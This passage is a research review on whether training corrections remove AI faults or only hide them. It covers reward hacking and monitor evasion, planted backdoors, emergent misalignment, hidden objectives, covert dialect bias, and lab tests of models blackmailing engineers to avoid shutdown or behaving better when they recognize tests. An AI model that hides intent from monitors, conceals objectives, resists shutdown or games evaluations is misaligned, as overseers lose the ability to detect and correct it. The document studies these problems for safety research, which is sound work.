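Monitors can also read the reasoning a model writes before its answer. According to a 2025 study that Wong and colleagues summarize, a model penalized for reasoning that reveals a plan to hack the reward can stop stating its intent but continue hacking. However, a 2025 report on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* found that training failed to get the language models of the time to reason covertly about harmful tasks when monitors checked both their reasoning and outputs.

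### Removing the incentive instead of detecting the hack

All of these methods need a detector that catches at least some of the bad behavior. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the incentive for multi-step hacks without detecting them. In these hacks, an early action looks harmless and leads to reward only later.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model to choose its first action to maximize the sum of the rewards at each step, r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + ..., often with less weight on later rewards. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) trains it to choose that action to maximize r₁ + a₁, where a₁ is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer in advance. It gains nothing from an early action whose only benefit is a hack at a later step.

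One of their experiments closely resembles training against a detector. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash had to summarize a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the application based only on the summary. A monitor penalized summaries that mentioned nationality, even implicitly. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

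With ordinary reinforcement learning, penalties from the monitor fell almost to zero, but the model's decisions were more accurate than they could have been without information about nationality. Farquhar and colleagues then changed only the nationality on each application. The model's score fell sharply, which showed that its decisions still depended on nationality. This is disguise, and the evidence is particularly convincing because the test didn't rely on the monitor or on anyone's reading of the summaries. With MONA, the model scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference.

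In another experiment, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but too easy. The resulting model earned a higher reward than the MONA model but did worse on separate, high-quality tests. In both experiments, MONA used the same rewards as ordinary training and differed only in not crediting the first step with the results of the second.

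When Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's prediction with the result of having a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision, the model went back to using nationality. The overseer's approval has to depend on whether a step looks sensible in advance, not on how well it turns out.

MONA can't prevent a hack that takes only one step, so it would not have stopped the lies in DolusChat or the sycophantic medical answers. It may also stop a model from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for current systems and would improve monitoring first. They expect it to become useful when developers can't tolerate even rare disguised failures and don't trust their monitor to find them all. In such cases, they compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which may leave resistant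 bacteria behind.

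## Models given a fault on purpose

Developers can confirm that a correction has removed a fault only if they know where else the fault might appear. Researchers who plant a fault in a model know which inputs trigger it, so they can try those inputs again after the correction. These models, called model organisms, therefore allow a better test of removal than most of the experiments described so far. However, a planted fault may not behave like one that arises by accident.

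Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, discuss what makes a good model organism in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Biologists can check whether a result from mice holds in people, but nobody can yet examine the future models that worry alignment researchers most. Golechha and colleagues therefore prefer faults that could plausibly arise the same way in a real model. They also want the fault to be dangerous and the model to be cheap to build. These aims conflict because the cheapest way to produce a fault is usually to train it in directly.

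### Backdoors

A backdoor is a behavior that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as a certain phrase. Ordinary tests will probably miss this fault because the model behaves normally without the trigger. Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models in 2024. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) and *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) later summarized the results. According to these summaries, safety training did not reliably remove the backdoors, and adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke the bad behavior, could teach models to recognize their triggers better and so conceal the fault.

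This is narrowing, and it isn't very surprising. If the trigger never appears during corrective training, the model never produces the bad behavior, so training has nothing to penalize. The backdoor then disappears only if what the model learns from ordinary inputs carries over to inputs with the trigger.

The result shows that a fault can survive safety training, but not that ordinary training creates such faults, or how often, because the researchers put this one there. Starace and colleagues go further, arguing that if training can't remove deception that researchers know about, it will have even more trouble with deception that nobody expected. But a planted backdoor appears only with its trigger, whereas an unplanned fault may appear in everyday use, where developers can find examples to correct. Starace and colleagues also describe the failure of safety training as complete, while Dubiński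 and colleagues write more cautiously that backdoors could persist "under some conditions".

### A detector that didn't transfer

Wen and colleagues directly tested whether a result from a planted fault carries over to an unplanned one. They started with a probe that MacDiarmid and colleagues built at Anthropic in 2024 to recognize when a backdoored model was writing flawed programs. Making the probe required only one question, whether the model was a helpful AI, with the answers "yes" and "no". Subtracting the activations for one answer from those for the other gave a direction, and the probe scored each program by how far the activations for that program lay along it.

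The probe's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was 99.3%. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad output higher than a randomly chosen good one, so 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect.

Wen and colleagues then applied a similar probe to the model that had become more convincing to human evaluators after RLHF. They replaced the simple direction with a small neural network and tried many settings and layers, but their best result was little better than chance.

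They conclude that planted faults are a poor benchmark for methods meant to catch unplanned ones. One possible explanation is that a backdoored model changes its behavior when the trigger appears, and a probe may only have to detect that change. The RLHF model, by contrast, was often attempting problems it couldn't solve. If its activations were much the same for wrong and correct programs, no probe could have distinguished them.

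The test doesn't show that probes are useless against deception that arises in training. Cundy and Gleave's probes worked well on lies that contradicted facts in the conversation, which a model can easily represent as false. The comparison also involved only one backdoored model and one model trained with RLHF. But it is a good reason not to assume that results about planted faults, including the discouraging ones, transfer to faults that arise in training, since a planted fault could be both unusually easy to detect and unusually hard to remove.

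### Faults that grow out of reward hacking

A more realistic approach is to create conditions in which a fault can develop and see whether it does. Some of this work studies emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior also misbehaves in unrelated situations. In the original example, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice.

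In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar effect in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They told models about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in the instructions or in documents added to the training data, and trained them on tasks where the cheating worked. The models learned to cheat and also became misaligned on tests unrelated to programming.

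They then gave the models ordinary RLHF safety training on chat-like prompts. According to Dubiński and colleagues, misalignment disappeared on chat-like tests, but as much as 70% of it remained on some agentic tests, where the model carries out a task instead of answering a question.

This is another case of narrowing, similar to what Williams and colleagues found when they added generic safety data to the therapy chatbot's training. The 70% is the worst figure, not a typical one. MacDiarmid and colleagues also found three remedies that worked: preventing the reward hacking, making the safety training more diverse, and inoculation prompting, which changes the instructions used in training. The success of more diverse training suggests that the misalignment survived mainly because the first correction didn't cover agentic tasks. If the model had learned to resist correction in general, broader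 coverage should have helped much less.

### Clean results on standard tests

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether several such remedies leave misalignment that standard tests miss. They fine-tuned OpenAI models on harmful examples and asked them eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck. They then repeated the questions with a cue from the harmful training data, such as a request to format the answer as code.

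| Remedy | Model | Misaligned answers, standard questions | Misaligned answers, with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing 20% insecure code with 80% harmless chats | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Mixing 20% poisonous fish recipes with 80% harmless recipes | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4 to 8.7% on three selected questions |
| Having users ask for insecure code for teaching purposes | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% |
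| Training on 10,000 harmless chats after the insecure code | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.41% |

The first three rows describe ways to keep a fault from developing. Only the last describes a correction made after the model had acquired the fault. With the cue, the corrected model gave a misaligned answer only about once in 250 answers. That was still ten times the rate without the cue, and the misaligned answers were concentrated in two of the eight questions. A model trained on 90% insecure code and 10% harmless chats gave misaligned answers 25% of the time with the same cue, so later training on harmless chats was evidently much more effective than mixing in a small share of them.

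The cue mattered even before anyone tried to correct the models. When Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, the share of misaligned answers rose from 20% to 65% when the prompt suggested a coding context. Dubiński and colleagues think that fine-tuning teaches both a general tendency to misbehave and a tendency tied to particular contexts, and that the remedies mostly suppress the general one. If they are right, the lower catch rate on standard tests is a result of selection, because the remaining failures depended on context from the start.

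Selection can still mislead a developer badly. One who knows that the training data included insecure code can test the model with coding prompts, but one who doesn't know which examples were harmful is unlikely to guess the right cue. More harmful data doesn't always make the problem more visible. On some questions, when the cue was present, misalignment peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and fell as the share rose further.

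All of these experiments used small-scale supervised fine-tuning. None of them rewarded models for their own answers, so the experiments can't show whether a model trained with rewards would learn to confine its misbehavior to untested contexts.

### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting means adding an instruction during training that permits or requests the unwanted behavior, such as a statement that reward hacking is acceptable on these coding tasks. Developers leave the instruction out when they release the model. The idea is that a model rewarded for cheating against its instructions may learn to break rules in general, and that giving it permission makes this less likely.

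Inoculation differs from most of the corrections in earlier sections because it doesn't penalize anything, so the model gains nothing by hiding its cheating from a detector. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90%, and that Anthropic had started using it to train Claude.

One risk is that the model learns to misbehave whenever it sees a similar instruction. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with a dataset of about 3,000 answers, 90 of which matched the biography of Hitler. The questions for those 90 all asked for an unusual answer format. Models trained on this data without inoculation gave their name as Hitler in 31% of responses when asked for it in that format. The researchers then trained ten models with an added instruction to "adopt an unexpected character" when roleplaying. Nine of them showed little or none of the persona when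 the prompt contained no such instruction.

When the researchers put the instruction back, those nine models called themselves Hitler almost every time, so the behavior was more common in this context than without inoculation. Instructions never to adopt an unexpected character also brought it out at substantial rates, which is more troubling because a developer might well write one as a precaution. However, the results varied widely between training runs, and with a differently worded inoculation the persona returned only in response to instructions very similar to the inoculation itself.

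Anthropic's use of the technique differs in that its models learn from their own answers and reason before answering, both of which probably help. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions. When it had written those answers itself, 11.6% of its responses to prompts containing the inoculation instruction were misaligned, compared with 21.6% when another model had written them. Training on its own answers also eliminated misalignment under instructions that only resembled the original.

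Training DeepSeek-V3.1 on examples from a model that reasoned first, with the reasoning included, reduced misalignment under the exact instruction from 18.4% to 3.1%. Training it on the same examples with the reasoning deleted reduced misalignment to 6.3%, so including the reasoning accounts for only a small part of the improvement.

None of this contradicts the reduction of 75 to 90%, because MacDiarmid and colleagues tested their models without the inoculation instruction. Their figure applies to ordinary use, and misalignment might still return if a user's instructions resembled the one used in training.

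### Attempts to repeat the result

Anthropic's models and training tasks aren't public, so Golechha and colleagues rebuilt the experiment with two sizes of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and two sizes of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open model. They used competitive programming problems with three built-in ways to cheat. Some models got descriptions of these in their instructions, which also prohibited cheating, and others learned about them from around 70,000 synthetic documents. A third group got both the instructions and the documents because of a configuration mistake.

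The models usually learned to cheat, but misalignment followed much less consistently. The researchers published detailed scores for some of the runs, mostly the more misaligned ones:

| How the model learned about the cheats | Average misalignment score | Score on the test of framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 4.0 to 6.4% | 4 to 27% |
| Documents | 5.7 to 12.8% | 15 to 65% |
| Both | 2.3 to 14.8% | 0 to 71% |

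Much of the increase came from that one test, so the averages make the misalignment look broader than it was. Some of it may also have had other causes. Training on the documents made two of the four models more misaligned before any reinforcement learning, which MacDiarmid and colleagues had not seen in their own model. When the larger gpt-oss model learned to cheat after receiving both the documents and the instructions, it became less misaligned than a version trained on the same tasks with the cheats disabled.

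Golechha and colleagues also replaced the tests' judge with a stricter one, because the original sometimes counted gibberish or a misread question as misalignment. This rarely mattered for Claude but often did for smaller models.

They tried inoculation on one small model and couldn't confirm the benefit. On two of the tests, the highest rates occurred with inoculation instructions. They didn't repeat the safety training on chat-like prompts, so the finding that misalignment survives in agentic tasks still rests on the original experiment.

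Two side results bear on how developers might detect such a fault. In a comparison of two runs of the smaller Olmo model, a stronger KL penalty left the rate of cheating about the same but made the written reasoning less honest. The model would work on a genuine solution in its reasoning and then cheat anyway. A KL penalty kept Cundy and Gleave's models closer to honest behavior, but it may also make monitoring a model's reasoning less reliable, although two runs are too few to settle this. The second result, on evaluation awareness, was that telling a misaligned model it was being tested reduced its misbehavior more than telling it to behave well did. The differences were small, and the researchers don't put much weight on them.

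Other researchers have since trained the larger gpt-oss model and another open model, Kimi K2.5, to cheat on a wider range of programming tasks, without giving them any documents about cheating. Both came to cheat often but showed essentially no broader misalignment, although the same two models became misaligned after supervised training on bad examples.

Even when misbehavior increases, cheating may not be the cause. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a model trained to follow assigned rules lied more after reinforcement learning that rewarded hacking. But ordinary reinforcement learning on bug-fixing tasks that nobody had deliberately made hackable also increased lying. Broad misalignment from reward hacking therefore seems possible but far from automatic, and it may depend on the model and on what its training data associates with cheating.

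### Models that aim to please the grader

A model that learns to cheat may become more focused on its score without becoming malicious. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) defines reward-seeking as choosing what the grader will reward even when the model knows its developers would object. Models trained to hack rewards were substantially more reward-seeking than the original models, and reward-seeking also increased during one company's production training run.

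The paper suggests that corrections could be less effective on reward-seeking models. If a model is trying to satisfy whatever grades it, penalizing a failure may teach it what the grader penalizes and leave its aims unchanged. It would then behave well under supervision but not necessarily elsewhere. This would explain how correction could produce narrowing even when the training examples were good. The paper offers this as a hypothesis and doesn't test it by correcting a reward-seeking model.

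### Looking for a hidden objective

In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues built a model with a similar aim and asked other researchers to find out what was wrong with it. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on synthetic documents describing 52 invented biases of reward models, such as rating recipes higher when they contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also began exploiting the other five, as well as new ones that it read about during a conversation. It had apparently learned to do whatever it believed reward models rate highly, not just a list of habits.

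At first the model sometimes admitted this when asked to explain its behavior, so Marks and colleagues gave admissions a low reward and included questions designed to draw them out. They were deliberately reproducing the kind of correction critics worry about, penalizing evidence of a fault while the rest of the training encouraged the fault itself.

Four teams who knew nothing about the training then investigated the model:

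| Team | Access | Found the objective? | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model's internals and training data | Yes | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model's internals and training data | Yes | 31 |
| 3 | Training data and, in practice, only conversations with the model | Yes | 10 |
| 4 | Conversations with the model | No | More than 70 |

The hours for the successful teams are counted up to when they discovered the documents about reward models. These documents made up about 450 of the 4.5 million text sequences (0.01%) in the pre-training data the teams received. Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the odd behaviors that came from the objective.

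The first two teams used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many features that tend to correspond to recognizable topics. Team 1 gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which features became active. One of them led to the documents. Marks and colleagues later found that an ordinary search by meaning, using the same sentence and a small unrelated model, returned one of the documents as its 20th result, so access to the training data may have mattered more than access to the model's internals. But when the researchers started from examples of the odd behavior instead, the features still led to the documents, while the search usually failed.

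The secrecy training had gaps even in text. It covered only replies in the assistant's own voice, and in one test the model revealed relevant information in 0.2% of those replies. When the researchers had the model write the user's side of the conversation too, the simulated user revealed something in 1.2% of conversations. When the model continued a passage describing the assistant from the outside, the rate was 11.4%. The model had learned to hide its objective only narrowly, in the situations the training covered.

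A fault trained to stay hidden from one check can evidently still be found by other checks, but several features of the experiment made this fault easier to find. The documents stated the biases outright, while a real model might pick up an objective from many examples that never mention it. They also appeared next to one another in the data and reused the same fictional names, which gave Team 3 one of its two ways of finding them. Technical problems cut the secrecy training short. Finally, the teams knew there was something to find, which a developer examining a new model may not know.

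Team 4's failure is hard to interpret for a different reason. Its members came from outside Anthropic, and with only four teams, differences in skill or luck could have affected the result. Marks and colleagues are confident that the team could have succeeded through conversation alone. The documents attributed the biases to a fictional Oxford study, and the model could list all 52 biases when asked about that study by name.

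## Measurements of overt and covert bias

Language models pick up racial bias from the text they learn from, not from experimenters planting it, and developers have long trained against its most recognizable forms. This training may change what a model associates with a named group without changing how it judges members of that group when the group isn't named. Gonen and Goldberg (2019) found an early version of this problem in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in language software. Methods for removing gender bias improved the standard bias scores, but words with the same gender stereotype still clustered together.

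*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) measured two kinds of racial bias in language models. Overt bias appears when the prompt names a race. Covert bias appears when the prompt doesn't mention race but includes text in African American English (AAE), a dialect associated with the descendants of enslaved African Americans.

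### The matched design

The covert test adapts a sociolinguistic method in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. Hofmann and colleagues gave each model a tweet in AAE or in Standardized American English (SAE), followed by an unfinished sentence about the person who wrote it. They measured how likely the model was to continue with each of 37 adjectives, such as "intelligent" or "lazy".

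One set of texts paired 2,019 AAE tweets with SAE translations, so the two texts in a pair differed in dialect but not in meaning. For example, "they be feelin too real", written about bad dreams, was translated as "they feel too real". A second set of tweets was unpaired. It offers less control but is more realistic, because people who write in different dialects also tend to write about different things. The results were similar overall for the two sets.

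In the paired test, the score for an adjective x is

q(x) = average of log [P(x | AAE text) / P(x | SAE text)].

A positive score means the model associates the adjective more with AAE. At a score of 0.1, the adjective is typically about 11% more likely after the AAE text. For the overt test, Hofmann and colleagues replaced the tweets with the words "black" and "white". Both tests measure the probabilities of single words, so even the overt test doesn't show how a chatbot would answer a user who asked about race.

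Two measures summarize the scores. Stereotype strength is the average score of the adjectives that Americans chose for African Americans in a 1933 study, minus the average score of the other adjectives. Favorability is the average rating of the five most strongly associated adjectives, on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

Hofmann and colleagues report that the models' covert stereotypes were more negative than any human stereotypes about African Americans ever recorded in an experiment. But participants in those experiments answered questions about a named race, so the comparison is between the models' covert associations and people's overt ones. People's stereotypes might also be more negative on a covert test.

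### GPT-3 and GPT-3.5

To find out what human feedback changes, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained without it, with GPT-3.5, which had been through RLHF. They used nine wordings of each test:

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | Change, in standard deviations | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overt stereotype strength | 0.135 | −0.119 | −1.3 | below 0.05 |
| Overt favorability | −0.221 | 1.047 | +3.2 | below 0.001 |
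| Covert stereotype strength | 0.153 | 0.187 | +0.6 | 0.3 |
| Covert favorability | −1.146 | −1.029 | +0.3 | 0.6 |

The fourth column is derived from the published averages and the spread between wordings. GPT-3's strongest overt associations included "aggressive" and "lazy", while GPT-3.5's were all positive, such as "brilliant" and "imaginative". Each model's five strongest covert associations were negative.

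The version that *Nature* published in August 2024 has the same results as the March preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), except that *Nature* prints GPT-3's overt favorability as 0.221 instead of −0.221. Only the negative value fits the test statistic that both versions give.

The wording changed from the preprint, where human feedback "teaches the language models to mask their racist attitudes", to the *Nature* version, where it "obscures" them. "Obscures" is better supported, because "teaches … to mask" implies that training rewarded concealment, and the study has no evidence of that.

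### Decisions about jobs and crimes

Hofmann and colleagues also tested whether dialect affected decisions by having models match 84 occupations to the writers of tweets. On average, the models were slightly less likely to match an occupation to a writer when the tweet was in AAE. The occupations most associated with AAE, such as cook and guard, generally didn't require a degree. Across all models, occupations more strongly associated with AAE tended to have lower prestige, and the strength of the association accounted for about 19% of the variation in prestige. For GPT-3.5 alone, the relationship was weak and could easily have been due to chance.

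In two imaginary trials, the only evidence was a tweet from the defendant. The models had to convict or acquit someone accused of an unspecified crime, and to choose between life and death for someone who had committed first-degree murder. The preprint gives the rates for each model:

| | Convictions, AAE | Convictions, SAE | Death sentences, AAE | Death sentences, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67.3% | 63.6% | 39.4% | 29.2% |
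| RoBERTa | 72.7% | 60.9% | 33.4% | 30.0% |
| T5 | – | – | 13.1% | 13.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-4 | 49.8% | 35.3% | 10.5% | 6.2% |

The tweets were unrelated to any crime, so the rates don't predict what a model would do with a real case file. They show that covert associations can affect a model's decisions as well as the adjectives it picks.

The gap in convictions was widest for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models trained with human feedback. These models also differ from the others in size, age and training data, so the comparison can't show whether the feedback widened the gap. Hofmann and colleagues didn't report these decisions for GPT-3, so there is no earlier measurement to compare with.

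### Did the covert bias grow, persist or escape attention?

In the GPT-3 comparison, covert bias was higher with human feedback, at 0.187 versus 0.153, but the increase wasn't statistically significant. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the published figures runs from a decrease of about 0.03 to an increase of about 0.10, so the data are compatible with a modest improvement or a rise of more than half. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that human feedback made covert bias worse, although the discussion in *Nature* states that models trained with human feedback show stronger covert prejudice.

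The evidence that larger models have more covert bias is somewhat stronger. In the T5 family, for example, stereotype strength rose from 0.005 in the smallest version to 0.113 in the largest. But making a model larger isn't the same as training it against bias, so this doesn't show that such training makes covert bias worse.

The data fit better with covert bias persisting while overt bias shrank. The difference between covert and overt stereotype strength grew from 0.018 to 0.306, and nearly 90% of that growth came from the fall in overt bias. Selection alone could therefore have lowered the catch rate for a developer who tested only for overt bias.

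The covert bias may have persisted because nobody trained against it. Hofmann and colleagues favor this explanation, and in *Nature* they added that common human-feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of AAE and SAE equally. If so, this is a case of narrowing, because the training covered named races but not dialects. The GPT-3 comparison can't confirm the explanation because it includes no model trained against covert bias.

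Two other points count against the idea that human feedback trained models to hide their bias. First, RoBERTa and T5 were not trained with human feedback, yet they also combined favorable overt stereotypes with very negative covert ones. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that filtering the training data also removes overt racism. Second, they argue that overt and covert stereotypes are fundamentally different kinds of bias. If so, reducing overt bias leaves covert bias in place but doesn't disguise it.

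### How much the comparison shows about human feedback

GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 differ in more than human feedback, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of that feedback, although Hofmann and colleagues write that it does. OpenAI built GPT-3.5 on a newer base model, trained on more recent text and a large amount of computer code. It also trained GPT-3.5 to follow instructions.

Any of these differences could have contributed to the more favorable overt stereotypes or hidden an effect on covert bias. For example, if the newer base model had started with stronger covert stereotypes and human feedback had then weakened them, the comparison would still show little change. Testing nine wordings doesn't help with this problem, because all nine measure the same two models.

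The comparison therefore shows that a model can score much better than its predecessor on overt bias but no better on covert bias, so overt tests are a poor guide to covert bias. It does not isolate the effect of human feedback, which would require testing the same model before and after training on that feedback.

### Covert bias in newer models

Later studies have found covert bias in newer models, but mostly in small or openly available ones, not in the most capable models of 2026. The study that tested the most models, *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026), also shows most clearly how hard the bias is to measure. It gave ten open models 260 sentences in four varieties of English and asked them to judge the speaker as a tenant, neighbor or roommate.

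On average, negative adjectives were about 17% more likely after AAE than after SAE. The direction was consistent, including across all ten models in the roommate test. But the effect was small relative to the variation between sentences and adjectives (0.18 standard deviations). It was also only modestly larger than the differences Abdullah and Orji found when they replaced the dialect text with trivial preferences, such as liking red or blue.

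AAE also made both "dirty" and "clean" more likely in the roommate test, and Nigerian Pidgin did the same for "loud" and "quiet". Because these are opposites, part of the effect may come from the models' unfamiliarity with the text. Hofmann and colleagues' measure of stereotype strength is less vulnerable to this because it subtracts the average score of the other adjectives. They also tested other dialects and deliberately noisy text, and concluded that a general bias against nonstandard writing couldn't explain their results.

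Abdullah and Orji write that alignment training does not change covert associations, but they mainly compare dialects, not models before and after such training. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) has the same limitation. It compares prompts that state the user's identity with prompts that only hint at it through dialect. Two open models were more cautious when the user stated an identity. This fits the idea that safety training teaches models to react mainly to explicit labels, although the researchers wrote the dialect prompts themselves and used only one wording for each dialect.

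Human feedback may penalize dialect as well as overlook it. Mire and colleagues, cited by Haq and Saldías, found that reward models tend to prefer text in mainstream English to text in AAE. Training on such a reward would make a model less likely to write in AAE. The finding doesn't show whether such training would also make the model judge AAE speakers more harshly.

### Training against the covert form

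In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) did train a model against covert bias. They first had three models rate AAE tweets and their SAE translations from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. All three generally gave the AAE versions lower ratings for positive traits and higher ratings for negative ones. Most of these differences grew when the models rated both versions side by side, as they might when ranking job applicants. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect was about 50% larger.

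Naming the dialect in the prompt didn't remove the bias, and in side-by-side ratings it made the bias worse for two of the three models. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contrary to Hofmann and colleagues' finding that overt bias is milder. But Kondapally and colleagues named a dialect by labeling tweets as AAE, whereas Hofmann and colleagues named a race in their overt test. Both results could hold if developers have trained mainly against negative statements about named races.

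To correct the bias, Kondapally and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to give each AAE tweet the rating it had originally given the SAE version. When the model rated tweets one at a time, the effect size fell for half of the traits and rose for others. The paper's lists of improved traits contradict each other, so these details are unreliable. Results were also mixed when the model rated tweets side by side, which the fine-tuning had not covered.

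The effect size can increase even when the gap in ratings narrows. Kondapally and colleagues divide the average gap by the standard deviation of the gaps, and fine-tuning can reduce both. If the average gap fell from 0.2 to 0.1 while the standard deviation fell from 0.5 to 0.2, the effect size would rise from 0.4 to 0.5. Fine-tuning may therefore have narrowed the gap in some of the apparent failures.

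Even so, the experiment shows that training aimed directly at covert bias can reduce at least some of it. The uneven results in side-by-side ratings suggest that the bias narrowed, but the original tests still detected what remained. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the fine-tuning taught the model to conceal it.

Another approach changes a model's activations while it runs, without retraining it. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six models with 14 to 70 billion parameters, all of which tended to continue AAE text in SAE. The researchers calculated the average difference between a model's activations for AAE and SAE versions of the same text, then added a multiple of that difference at four layers. This shifted the models' preferences toward continuing in the user's dialect more effectively than fine-tuning did. However, the experiment measured which dialect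 a model prefers to write, and a model that readily writes AAE might still judge its speakers harshly.

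## Laboratories' records of correcting their own models

AI companies can study how correction affects the models people use, and they know how each model behaved before it was corrected. They also decide what to publish. Most of the available figures come from the companies or from researchers working with them, and outsiders can't rerun the training to check them.

### Training on scenarios like the test

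In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Kutasov and colleagues describe how the company tried to correct this in Claude. Their three tests gave the model a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. On average, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time.

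The researchers first had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios built like the tests, and kept about 10,000 conversations in which an automated judge confirmed that the assistant had not taken the unethical option. Training on these conversations helped surprisingly little.

They then improved the examples by adding instructions to the prompt used to generate the answers, such as to be open about uncertainty and to leave final decisions to humans. They deleted these instructions before training. The new answers were more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation, whereas the old ones had often just ignored the unethical option.

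| Training data | Tokens | Misbehavior on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, with the right action | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with ethical reasoning | About 29 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users about ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Correcting a model by training it on scenarios like the tests did not improve its results in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such corrections risky because "they reduce our ability to detect misalignment without substantially reducing misalignment in general".

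This is narrowing, and it makes the test worse at detecting the fault. If runs are independent, 20 of them would have had a 99% chance of exposing the fault at least once in the original model, but the chance is 18% when the fault appears in only 1% of runs. The audits could still find the remaining misbehavior as easily as before, so there is no evidence here that the model had learned to disguise it.

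### Training on advice and reasons

The data in the last row of the table consists of conversations in which a user, rather than Claude, faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice, so the model is never trained on the situation in the tests. Training on these conversations matched the best result with about 1/28 as much data, and produced the best overall score for misaligned behavior on an older version of Anthropic's automated audit.

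In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should think and behave. Without that step, misbehavior on the tests fell only to 19%, so the subject matter alone doesn't explain the full drop.

Kutasov and colleagues think the original fault came mainly from a gap in safety training, which then consisted almost entirely of chats in which the model had no tools. In support of this explanation, adding tool definitions and more varied instructions to Anthropic's ordinary safety chats made the test scores improve faster, although the model never needed the tools. MacDiarmid and colleagues' misaligned models had a similar gap after safety training on chats.

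Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on synthetic documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. A large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefits of the documents survived further reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behavior. They don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to hack rewards in tasks that encourage it. As far as they could tell, training was not rewarding the fault they reduced, so it should be one of the easier kinds to remove.

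Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on scenarios like those in the tests. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail when tested, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or either of the Claude 4.6 models. Its blackmail score was therefore a poor guide to its behavior elsewhere. The comparison doesn't show that the narrow correction made Sonnet 4.5 worse, because the later models had better safety training in several respects.

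### Did the models recognize the tests?

A model may also score well because it recognizes that it is being tested. Kutasov and colleagues ruled out the possibility that their models had read about the published blackmail scenario in pre-training by using models whose pre-training data predated it. But a model can still recognize an artificial situation that it hasn't read about.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment that suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being in a test. The model's blackmail rate on the original scenario rose from 0% to about 7%, so recognizing the test probably accounts for some of its perfect score. It is hard to say how much of the overall improvement over Sonnet 4 comes from this recognition, because Sonnet 4's 22% was an average over three tests. Training on similar scenarios may have taught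 Sonnet 4.5 to recognize them, but confirming that would require repeating the measurement on a version without that training.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for scheming, found that their training made models take covert actions much less often but remark more often on being tested. When the researchers edited out those remarks, covert actions increased. Apollo's Hobbhahn (2025) describes these results in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*.

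Awareness of being tested therefore contributed to the good scores. The edits can't measure exactly how much, because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it, and deleting a remark may change the rest of its reasoning in unintended ways.

OpenAI's March 2026 post *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* reports that ordinary capability training made its o3 model more aware of being tested. Before any safety training, the rate at which o3 mentioned being in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% on such tests.

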